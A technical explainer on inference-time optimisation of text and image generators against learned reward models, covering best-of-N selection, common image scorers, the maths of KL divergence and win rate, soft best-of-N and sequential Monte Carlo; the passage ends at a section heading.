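# Best-of-N and reward-guided search at inference time: optimising generators against learned reward models

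## What does it mean to optimise a generator with a learned reward model at inference time?

Best-of-N selection gets better text or pictures from a generative model without retraining it. The software generates N complete outputs for one prompt, a second model scores each of them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose someone asks an image model for "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" and the software generates eight pictures. A scoring network, trained on people's choices between images, gives them 0.28, −0.42, 0.98, 0.66, −0.15, 1.38, 0.05 and −0.90 (invented but realistic scores). The user receives the sixth picture, and the software discards the other seven.

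The unmodified image model in this example is the reference generator, and each of the eight pictures is a candidate. The scoring network is a reward model, which papers on image generation often call a verifier. Its score is the proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality, meaning how good the picture is for the person who asked for it. The generator's weights don't change, so all the improvement comes from extra computation at inference time, when people use the model. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call best-of-N the simplest member of a family that also includes methods for steering an output while it is being generated. Search pressure is how strongly any of these methods pushes towards a high proxy reward, and in best-of-N it increases with N.

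### Where the candidates come from

For any prompt, a generator defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each run draws one of them.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. To sample, the software picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so eight draws would give eight copies of one answer and there would be no differences for the reward model to score. Nakano,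 Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human evaluations to tune the sampling temperature to 0.8 for *WebGPT*, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering a question.

Diffusion models, the usual generators for images, work on the whole picture at once. In training, the software mixes a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε in a known proportion:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t grows, and the network learns to estimate x₀ from the mixture. Generation runs in reverse, starting from a noise vector, which is an array of random numbers. At each denoising step, the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler uses that estimate to replace the current mixture with a slightly less noisy one.

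A deterministic sampler solves an ordinary differential equation and adds no further randomness, so the same prompt and noise vector always give the same picture. A stochastic sampler injects fresh noise along the way. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, point out that the network itself is deterministic, so a fixed mapping leads from all the injected noise to the finished image. With a deterministic sampler, eight candidates come from eight noise vectors, and best-of-N is a search for a good one, which they call random search. The search is worth doing because some noise vectors lead to better pictures than others, while extra denoising steps stop helping after a few dozen. Ma, Tong and colleagues measure compute in number of function evaluations (NFE), meaning passes through the network. The image model FLUX.1-dev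 needs 30 passes per picture in their set-up, so a search limited to 2,880 passes can generate 96 candidates.

### How a reward model learns from people

Most reward models start from comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Their public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. They took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number.

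How much higher follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sixth bicycle picture scored 1.38 and the first scored 0.28. The formula turns the difference of 1.10 into a probability of 0.75, so three people in four should pick the sixth. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. This penalty is 0.29 if the annotator picks the sixth picture and 1.39 if they pick the first, in which case the update pulls the two scores closer together.

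Adding 5 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards, so a score of 1.38 has no meaning alone. Because annotators compare outputs for the same prompt, scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which needs only the ranking within a prompt, but it makes a single passing score for all prompts unreliable.

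The alternative is regression on ratings, in which people rate single outputs and the model learns to predict the average rating. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, used both methods. Both of its scorers used CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. One was a linear regression from an image's CLIP vector to its mean rating in AVA, a collection of rated photographs. The other learned from 15,000 pairwise comparisons to predict which of two images a person would prefer.

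Ratings provide the absolute scale that comparisons lack only if the raters share one. The AVA votes come from a photography contest website, where members judged each picture against a theme. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that photographs entered under themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. A regression on the raw averages therefore mixes the effect of a grim subject with that of poor photography.

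### What the common image scorers learned from

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which is widely used in research on image search, is a regression of this sort. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP's image vector, fitted to people's ratings of how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10. The model does not take the prompt as input, so it does not penalise a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. Other architectures predicted the ratings slightly better, but the developers kept the linear one because its rankings looked best to them. Taylor and colleagues found that about 60% of the rated images are the contest photographs and most of the rest are early AI-generated pictures. Of the 294 enthusiasts who rated the AI-generated pictures, the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The predictor's scores vary by artist, with a median of 7.09 for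 the Paris street scenes of Edouard Cortès and 5.51 for Picasso.

CLIPScore has the opposite limitation. It measures only how well an image and a text match, without using human preferences. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging captions. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula, which takes the cosine of the angle between the image and text CLIP vectors, replaces a negative value with zero, and multiplies by 2.5. For example, a cosine of 0.28 gives a score of 0.70.

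ImageReward and PickScore both take the prompt and the image as input, and both were trained on people's choices, but those choices came from very different people. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators through a data company and trained them with written guidelines. The annotators rated images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free web app where users wrote their own prompts, and logged which of two images each user kept. They argue that only the person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for. The test results give this some support, since PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human judges who had not written the prompts. Random guessing and the LAION predictor both scored 56.8%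 (ties earn half marks).

ImageReward scored only 61.1% on that test and 65.1% on its own test set, where its annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate. Each scorer performs best on data collected the same way as its training data, but even there it gets about one in three comparisons wrong.

The Human Preference Score series shows how scorers become outdated as new generators appear. HPSv2 is a CLIP model fine-tuned on a large set of comparisons, with no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added newer generators and high-quality real photographs, switched to a larger vision-language model, and replaced the single score with a mean and a spread to allow for inconsistent annotators. Less than a year later, *HPSv3++* (2026) showed that HPSv3 misranked images from generators of different strengths and gave high scores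 to some off-topic images. The new data behind HPSv3++ compare images that a single generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same prompt. Best-of-N requires this kind of comparison, which is harder than telling a strong generator's image from a weak one's.

| Scorer | Input | Built on | Learned from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor V2 | Image only | CLIP ViT-L/14 | About 430,000 images with ratings from 1 to 10 | Taylor and colleagues |
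| CLIPScore | Text and image | CLIP | 400 million web images with captions; no preference data | *CLIPScore* |
| ImageReward | Prompt and image | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | Prompt and image | CLIP-H | 583,747 choices by 4,375 app users | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | Prompt and image | CLIP | 798,000 choices over 434,000 images | Ma, Shui and colleagues |
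| HPSv3 | Prompt and image | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images | Ma, Shui and colleagues |
| HPSv3++ | Prompt, image and the generator's stage of reinforcement learning | Qwen3-VL-8B | HPSv3's data plus 212,000 comparisons on Qwen-Image pictures | *HPSv3++* |

### Proxy reward and true quality

The third bicycle picture scored 0.98 and the sixth scored 1.38. By the Bradley–Terry formula, about 40% of people should prefer the third, even if the reward model describes the population perfectly. The person who typed the prompt may well be one of them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) therefore treats true quality as different for each person. It fits a separate reward to each of 631 heavy users of the Pick-a-Pic app and tests it on 50 held-back choices per user.

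Reward models also mispredict the population's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned a bias towards length, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. To measure such gaps, researchers need a measure of true quality that the search did not use: new human judgements, a known correct answer, or a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for the human in a simulation.

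For some tasks the gap nearly closes. A unit test runs a program and compares its output with the expected one, and if any of the N candidate programs passes, selection will pick one that passes. A wrong program can still pass if the tests are incomplete. For images, Ma, Tong and colleagues imitated this situation with an "oracle verifier", which selects images using the same metric later used to grade them. They present it as a proof of concept, since the final grade isn't available in advance outside a benchmark.

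A learned reward is subject to Goodhart's law, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In overoptimisation, or reward hacking, searching harder keeps raising the learned reward while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues already saw this with their summaries in 2020.

### From reranked summaries to current practice

That work used best-of-N mainly to test metrics. Best-of-N needs no training, so the team could select summaries by any metric and ask labellers to judge them. They tried their reward models and ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference.

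The best version of WebGPT drew 64 answers to each question and returned the one its reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred that answer to one from the same model without selection 68% of the time. Using reinforcement learning to update the generator's weights against the same reward model achieved 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts let the system visit more websites and then judge what it found with hindsight. Part of that advantage is specific to browsing, so the 10-point gap may not carry over to ordinary text generation.

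*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the first DALL-E paper, came out ten months before WebGPT and already used best-of-N for images. By default, it drew 512 images per caption and kept those that a CLIP-style model scored as the best matches. Selection by learned human preference arrived in 2023. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt and used PickScore to select one, which human judges preferred to the plain model's image 71.4% of the time. The judges were the team's friends and colleagues. The 100 images came from 5 noise vectors combined with 20 rewordings of the prompt, so the figure does not isolate the effect of choosing among noise vectors. Selection also works on generators that outsiders cannot inspect. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) improved DALL-E 3's prompt alignment by picking the best of three images obtained through its public interface.

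Recent selectors do more than pick the highest-scoring image from one batch. The HPSv3 paper describes running several image generators on the user's prompt, keeping the generator with the highest average score, and then selecting its best image over several further rounds. *Distribution-Calibrated Candidate Selection for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) chooses among four pictures of a particular subject, such as someone's dog, by weighing likeness, match to the prompt, and repetition of pictures chosen for earlier prompts. The paper recommends this method only where quality matters more than throughput, because it generates several pictures for each one it delivers.

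One way to avoid running a search for every output is to select during training and then serve single outputs. Uehara and colleagues describe using selected outputs as extra training data, or training the generator to imitate the whole search procedure. Search can also be applied to a model that has already been fine-tuned. Ma, Tong and colleagues ran a search on a version of Stable Diffusion XL that others had fine-tuned on human preferences. The search raised its PickScore from 22.54 to 23.54, while the fine-tuning had added only 0.15.

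Scorers also filter the data used to train other models, including other scorers. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on images that the LAION predictor had scored 5 or higher. For HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose which real photographs to use as examples of high quality. For HPSv3++, the team discarded a human label whenever HPSv3 and a second automatic judge both disagreed with it, which removed about 97,000 of 309,000 labels. Some of these were surely mistakes, but others may have been correct labels that HPSv3 got wrong, and those would be the most useful for training a successor.

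## What does taking the best of N samples do to the output distribution?

Best-of-N changes the probability distribution that outputs are drawn from. A user who sees only the highest-scoring of eight bicycle pictures is in effect sampling from a new generator, which produces high-scoring pictures more often than the original. The new distribution has a short formula, and most of what theorists know about best-of-N follows from it.

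The formula assumes that the N candidates are independent draws from the reference generator. It does not strictly apply to the PickScore experiment, for example, because its 100 images shared noise vectors and prompt wordings.

### The density of the winner

The reference generator gives an output y probability density p(y). F(y) is the probability that a new sample from the same generator scores no higher than y under the proxy reward. This is y's rank as a fraction, so F(y) = 0.9 means that y scores at least as high as 90% of the generator's outputs for this prompt.

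For y to win, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Each of them does so with probability F(y), and because the draws are independent, all of them do so with probability F(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could have been the winning one, which adds a factor of N:

p_N(y) = N · F(y)^(N−1) · p(y)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form, which assumes that no two outputs tie. With N = 8, an output of median rank becomes one-sixteenth as common, since 8 × 0.5⁷ is 0.0625. An output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as common, and the best outputs 8 times as common. Outputs at about the 74th percentile are as common as before.

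Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the generator. If the generator draws a correct bicycle chain once in a million pictures, best-of-8 returns one at most eight times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. Theorists use "coverage" for the probability that the reference generator gives to the outputs a better policy would produce. When coverage is poor, selection needs a very large N to find those outputs.

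The same formula applies to image search. With a deterministic sampler, best-of-N changes the distribution of noise vectors from a Gaussian to that Gaussian multiplied by N · F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the generator's images that score no higher than the one the noise vector produces.

The scores enter the formula only through F, so only their ranking matters. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to estimate the ratio p_N(y)/p(y) by drawing more outputs and counting how many score below y. This works even for a commercial model whose interface returns text without probabilities. The drawback is that best-of-N ignores how far the winning candidate's score is above the others.

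### Win rate and KL divergence

When the reward model is used to compare the best-of-N output with a single ordinary draw, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this. Of N + 1 outputs drawn from the generator, N are assigned to best-of-N and the last to the plain generator. Each output is equally likely to score highest, so the probability that the highest-scoring one belongs to best-of-N is the share of outputs assigned to it.

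This number is the same for every prompt, generator and reward model, so it does not measure quality. For WebGPT's best-of-64 it is 98.5%, but human labellers preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time. Part of that gap comes from disagreement between people, and part from errors in the reward model.

KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference generator. It is the average, over the outputs that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of p_N(y)/p(y). From the density formula, that logarithm is log N + (N − 1) · log F(y). The rank of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so the winner's rank is the largest of N uniform numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/N. Substituting this gives

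KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why the answer is close to log N. If a system kept drawing until it got an output from the top 1/N of the distribution, the KL divergence would be exactly log N. Best-of-N does something similar with a softer cut-off, and ends up as much as one nat lower.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the formula for continuous outputs such as images as well as for text. Mroueh also gives results for other measures of distance, including total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For best-of-8 it is 0.65, so even a modest N moves most of the probability.

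Researchers track the KL divergence because a small value suggests that the generator has kept its other abilities and behaviours. Gui and colleagues measured one such behaviour, reply length, on a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with very little change in average reply length, while models fine-tuned to similar win rates showed larger changes.

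### What each doubling of N adds

Neither the win rate nor the KL divergence measures how much the score rises. That depends on how widely the scores vary for the prompt. If they follow a bell curve, the average gain is their standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general integral, which for the maximum is

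N · ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. This is the density of the winner again, with a score in place of an output.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate under the proxy | Expected maximum (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
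| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

A University of Washington table lists these maxima as 0.56 for N = 2, 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.42 for N = 8. The first doubling adds 0.56 standard deviations, the second 0.47 and the third 0.39. Between 64 and 1,000 candidates, each doubling adds only about 0.23 and requires as many new candidates as have already been drawn.

Once N is large, each doubling adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, so the distribution keeps moving at a steady rate while the score rises more and more slowly. OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats would take an N of about 60,000, and concluded that best-of-N suits only a small amount of optimisation.

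The third column can also mislead on prompts where all the candidates are alike. Best-of-16 has a 94% win rate under the proxy even if the sixteen pictures' scores differ by only a few hundredths of a point, but the gain in score is then 1.77 times a very small standard deviation.

### When outputs repeat

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula is only an upper bound for language models, although papers had quoted it as exact for several years. The derivation assumed that no two draws tie, but a language model can produce the same reply twice.

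Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all N draws are the worse answer, which has probability 1/2^N. The exact KL divergence is

KL = log 2 − h(1/2^N), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The true KL divergence is 0.46 nats at N = 4 and 0.69 at N = 16, compared with 0.64 and 1.84 from the formula. The formula grows without limit, but the true value cannot exceed log 2, because selection can at most double the better answer's probability, from one half to one.

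The win rate also levels off. When N is large, best-of-N almost always returns the better answer, but the plain generator returns that same answer half the time. Each of these ties counts as half a win, so the win rate approaches 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, even though N/(N + 1) approaches 1.

When the same output can be drawn more than once, the exact probability of returning y is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the probability that all N draws score no higher than y, and subtracting the second removes the cases in which they all score lower.

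How much the correction matters depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no single output has a probability above δ. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is below 0.01 nats. Long answers to open questions easily meet that condition, but short factual answers do not. When Google's Gemma 9B model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high by N = 20. For such cases, the paper proposes an estimator based on the probability that the reference generator gives to the selected output. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials suggest that on average the estimator does not fall below the true value, though this remains a conjecture. Images drawn from continuous noise almost never repeat, so the original formula applies to them as long as their scores don't tie.

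Many papers compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence from the reference generator. Those that used the formula overstated the divergence of best-of-N, so the mistake made the method look worse than it was.

### The best possible trade of reward for KL

Those plots raise the question of which distribution has the highest average reward for a given KL divergence. The answer is the tilted distribution:

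p_λ(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ is a temperature applied to the scores, separate from the temperature that controls how a language model picks tokens. A high λ leaves the reference distribution almost unchanged, and a low λ concentrates it on the highest-scoring outputs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the standard way to train a generator against a reward model, targets this same distribution.

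The proof takes a few lines. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = λ log Z + λ log(p_λ(y)/p(y)). Averaging both sides over any other distribution q gives

average reward of q = λ log Z + λ · KL(q from p) − λ · KL(q from p_λ)

The first two terms are the same for all distributions q that are equally far from p. The last term lowers the reward unless q is the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution alone has the highest reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the reward a method loses is λ times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution, so a method that gets nearly the best reward must produce nearly the same outputs.

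Best-of-N can fall well short of the tilted distribution that has the same KL divergence from the reference. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) includes an example with three possible outputs, here labelled A, B and C. The table compares the two distributions for best-of-4, where the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

| Output | Score | Reference generator | Best-of-4 | Tilted distribution |
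|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | 75.0% | 31.6% | 46.6% |
| B | 0.164 | 20.0% | 49.8% | 19.3% |
| C | 0.820 | 5.0% | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| Average score | | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |

Best-of-4 returns B half the time. B scores higher than A, the most common output, and best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so it ignores that B is only slightly better than A while C is far better than both. The tilted distribution uses the sizes of the scores and moves its probability to C. In this example, best-of-N gets close to the optimum only at an N of about 50, when C nearly always appears among the candidates.

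With many possible outputs and Gaussian scores, the shortfall is much smaller. Tilting a standard Gaussian shifts its mean to √(2 · KL) without changing its width. The best possible average scores at the KL divergences of best-of-4, 16, 64 and 1,000 are therefore 1.13, 1.92, 2.52 and 3.44 standard deviations. Best-of-N achieves 1.03, 1.77, 2.34 and 3.24, between 91% and 94% of the optimum. Mroueh proves that no alignment method can exceed the √(2 · KL) limit unless the reference generator's scores have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

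Best-of-N is nearly optimal if the aim is to maximise the win rate, regardless of margin. Gui and colleagues show that the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is a tilted distribution with the rank F(y) in place of the reward. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, their formulas give an optimal win rate of 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4.

Best-of-N is a tilted distribution. Since F^(N−1) equals e^((N−1) · log F), it tilts by the logarithm of the rank, with a temperature of 1/(N − 1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores, best-of-N matches the ordinary tilted distribution if and only if the reward is a rescaled and shifted log-rank. Because the logarithm is steep at low ranks and almost flat near the top, best-of-N is good at removing poor outputs but hardly distinguishes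 among the best ones. With N = 8, the factor that multiplies the probability of an output at the 99th percentile is 93% as large as the factor for the best output.

Yang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as outputs get longer. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of a real language model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed the first assumption, allowing each token to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results require N to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 10-token reply needs 3 candidates and a 100-token reply needs about 22,000. The theorems help explain why best-of-N does well in experiments, but they don't guarantee that best-of-16 is near the optimum for a page of text.

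An alternative to best-of-N is to draw candidates one at a time and return the first whose score passes a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. Matching the 80% win rate of best-of-4 requires a threshold that the top 40% of outputs pass. This takes 2.5 draws on average instead of 4, but it moves the output distribution further from the reference generator's, with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats instead of 0.64. Each prompt also needs its own threshold.

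### Soft best-of-N

No one can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible output. Soft best-of-N approximates it with the candidates at hand. It draws N candidates and scores them as usual, then picks the winner at random, choosing candidate i with probability

e^(r_i/λ) / (e^(r_1/λ) + … + e^(r_N/λ))

With λ = 0.5, the sixth of the eight bicycle pictures (score 1.38) is chosen 51% of the time, the third (0.98) 23% and the fourth (0.66) 12%. The other five share the remaining 14%. With λ = 0.1, the sixth is chosen 98% of the time.

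The distributions discussed so far are all limiting cases of this method. As λ falls towards zero, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows, the choice among the candidates approaches uniform, which is equivalent to one draw from the reference generator. If λ stays fixed and N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution with that λ.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between soft best-of-N's output distribution and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine and λ is the temperature. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats, this bound requires 28 candidates at λ = 1 but about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. Low temperatures require more candidates because they concentrate the tilted distribution on a few rare outputs, which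 must be drawn before they can be selected.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the distance from the reference generator instead. They first convert each reward to a rank between 0 and 1, and write β for 1/λ. The KL divergence is then at most

log( N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−β)) )

With β = 2 and N = 64 the bound is 1.9 nats. As N grows, the bound approaches β nats but never exceeds it. Ordinary best-of-N has no such limit when outputs rarely repeat, so its search pressure keeps growing with N. This limit makes soft best-of-N a candidate remedy for overoptimisation, but the system sometimes generates the highest-scoring output and then selects a different one.

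### Estimating every N from one pool

Anyone choosing N needs to know how quality changes with it. One way to measure this is to run best-of-N many times for each N and average the results, but every run at N = 64 uses 64 new outputs to produce a single measurement. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer outputs.

They draw one pool of M outputs per question, with M at least as large as the largest N of interest. Every subset of size N is a valid set of best-of-N candidates, so the estimate is the average quality of the winner over all possible subsets. There is no need to list them. Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst to best. The output in position i wins exactly those subsets in which the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 outputs below it, so its weight is

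C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The eight bicycle pictures can be used as a pool from which to draw N samples. For N = 4 there are 70 possible subsets. The best picture has the highest score in 35 of them, the second-best in 20, the third in 10, the fourth in 4 and the fifth in 1. The bottom three are never selected. Weighting each picture's score by how often it is selected gives an expected proxy reward of 1.08. The expected reward is 0.24 for N = 1, 0.69 for N = 2 and 1.38 for N = 8, so successive doublings of N add 0.46, 0.39 and 0.30.

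The estimator is most useful for averaging a measure of quality other than the proxy reward. The proxy is used to select the best sample in each subset, and a human or a second model then rates that sample. Nakano and colleagues used a validation reward model trained on a separate part of their comparison data. Its estimates matched human preferences well for N up to 64, though the team expected it to overestimate quality at larger N.

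The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many pools), but it becomes less precise as N approaches M. At N = M there is only one subset, so the estimate for that question depends on a single output. The estimates for all values of N also use the same pool, so a lucky draw raises the whole curve, and the curve can look smoother and more certain than it is.

Schweisthal and colleagues adapted the method to pools that contain repeated outputs, and to the common situation in which a company has a user rating for only one ordinary output per prompt. They draw extra unrated outputs to estimate each rated output's rank, and combine a model that predicts ratings with a correction based on the actual ones. The correction weights each rating by N · F^(N−1), the density ratio of best-of-N. At N = 64, that weight is above 1 only for the top 6.4% of outputs, so about 64 of 1,000 rated outputs would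 carry more than 98% of the total weight. This makes large values of N the hardest to evaluate from existing ratings.

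## How do sequential Monte Carlo and tree search use the reward before an output is finished?

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on outputs it discards. In the FLUX.1-dev search described earlier, 2,850 of the 2,880 network passes go into the 95 rejected pictures. If the prompt asks for a bicycle and a half-finished picture has no room for one, the remaining passes on that picture are wasted.

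Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) scores partial outputs during generation, drops those with low scores and copies those with high scores. This moves computation to more promising outputs, but SMC uses no less computation than best-of-N with the same number of outputs, because the number in progress stays constant.

### A round of resampling

SMC is designed to sample from the tilted distribution. It works on K particles, each a partly generated output, such as a half-denoised image or the first half of a reply.

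1. Start K particles. For images, these are K noise vectors.
2. Extend each particle by one or more steps with the reference generator.
3. Estimate the reward each particle will get when it is finished, and convert the estimate into a weight.
4. Resample, which means drawing K particles from the current K at random, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete.

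Suppose four half-finished bicycle pictures have the estimated final scores below, and the temperature λ is 0.5.

| Particle | Estimated score | Weight, e^(score/0.5) | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6.05 | 55% | 2.19 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.32 | 30% | 1.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.22 | 11% | 0.44 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.45 | 4% | 0.16 |

Suppose the four draws are A, A, B and B. C and D are dropped, and the computation they would have used goes to second copies of A and B.

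The two copies of A start out identical and diverge only if the sampler adds fresh noise at later steps. The usual samplers for flow models such as FLUX are deterministic, so the copies would stay identical. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that each flow model has stochastic processes that match its distribution at every step, and *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts SMC to these models.

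In the next round, each weight depends on how much the estimate has changed. If the copies of A now score 1.2 and 0.7, and the copies of B score 1.0 and 0.5, the changes are +0.3, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.1. The chances per draw are 33%, 12%, 40% and 15%. The better copy of B gets a higher chance than the better copy of A, despite its lower score, because the first round's weights already favoured A for its higher estimate. When all the weights along a particle's history are multiplied, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave only e^(final reward/λ), the factor in the tilted distribution.

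Because of this cancellation, the finished particles approach the tilted distribution as K grows, even if the intermediate estimates are poor. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* that an SMC run with no resampling until the end is plain importance sampling. Returning one output from that run is soft best-of-N. Scoring the particles earlier makes a difference only when K is limited, and its effect then depends heavily on how good the intermediate estimates are.

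### Estimating the reward of an unfinished output

The ideal estimate is the soft value of the particle x_t:

V(x_t) = λ · log E[ e^(r(x₀)/λ) ]

The average E runs over all the ways the generator could finish x_t. If a particle is equally likely to finish with a score of 0 or 1, its average final score is 0.5, but its soft value is 0.72 at λ = 0.5 and 0.93 at λ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to high final scores. Uehara and colleagues show that multiplying the generator's probability for each next step by e^(V/λ) would give exact samples from the tilted distribution, and they classify inference-time methods by how they approximate this.

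For diffusion models, an ordinary reward model can score the network's current prediction of the clean image, which approximates the soft value with little computation. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) describe the two shortcuts in this method in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*. The first replaces the soft value with the average final reward, and the second replaces that average with the reward of the average image. Early in generation, the average image is a blur because the noise could still become many different pictures, whereas reward models are trained on sharp ones. In a two-dimensional test, Jain and colleagues found the predictions fairly accurate near the end of the run and essentially random near the start.

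Another option, which takes more computation, is to finish the picture before scoring it. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) does this at 51 evenly spaced times, running the remaining denoising steps from each particle, scoring the endpoint, and then returning to the unfinished particle. If the extra runs use the same step size, they add up to about 25 full generations per particle. Each endpoint is still only one of many possible endings. Jain and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with the average over 1,000 completions, and both had large errors that mostly grew with the noise level.

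The software can also learn the value function in advance. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) starts by running the pretrained generator many times and storing every intermediate state with the final reward of its run. This only has to be done once, but the learned function works only for that reward and generator. Singhal and colleagues added noise to real data and trained a network to predict the reward of the clean version. In a test where the reward was an image classifier's probability for a requested class, this raised the average from 0.59 to 0.88 with four particles.

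An ordinary language model writes from left to right and produces no draft of the finished text along the way. A half-written solution may still end up right or wrong, and a reward model trained on complete answers can't score it reliably. Text systems therefore use a learned value function or a process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. A process reward model typically estimates whether the steps so far are correct, which is related to but different from the chance of a good final answer.

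### Feynman-Kac steering

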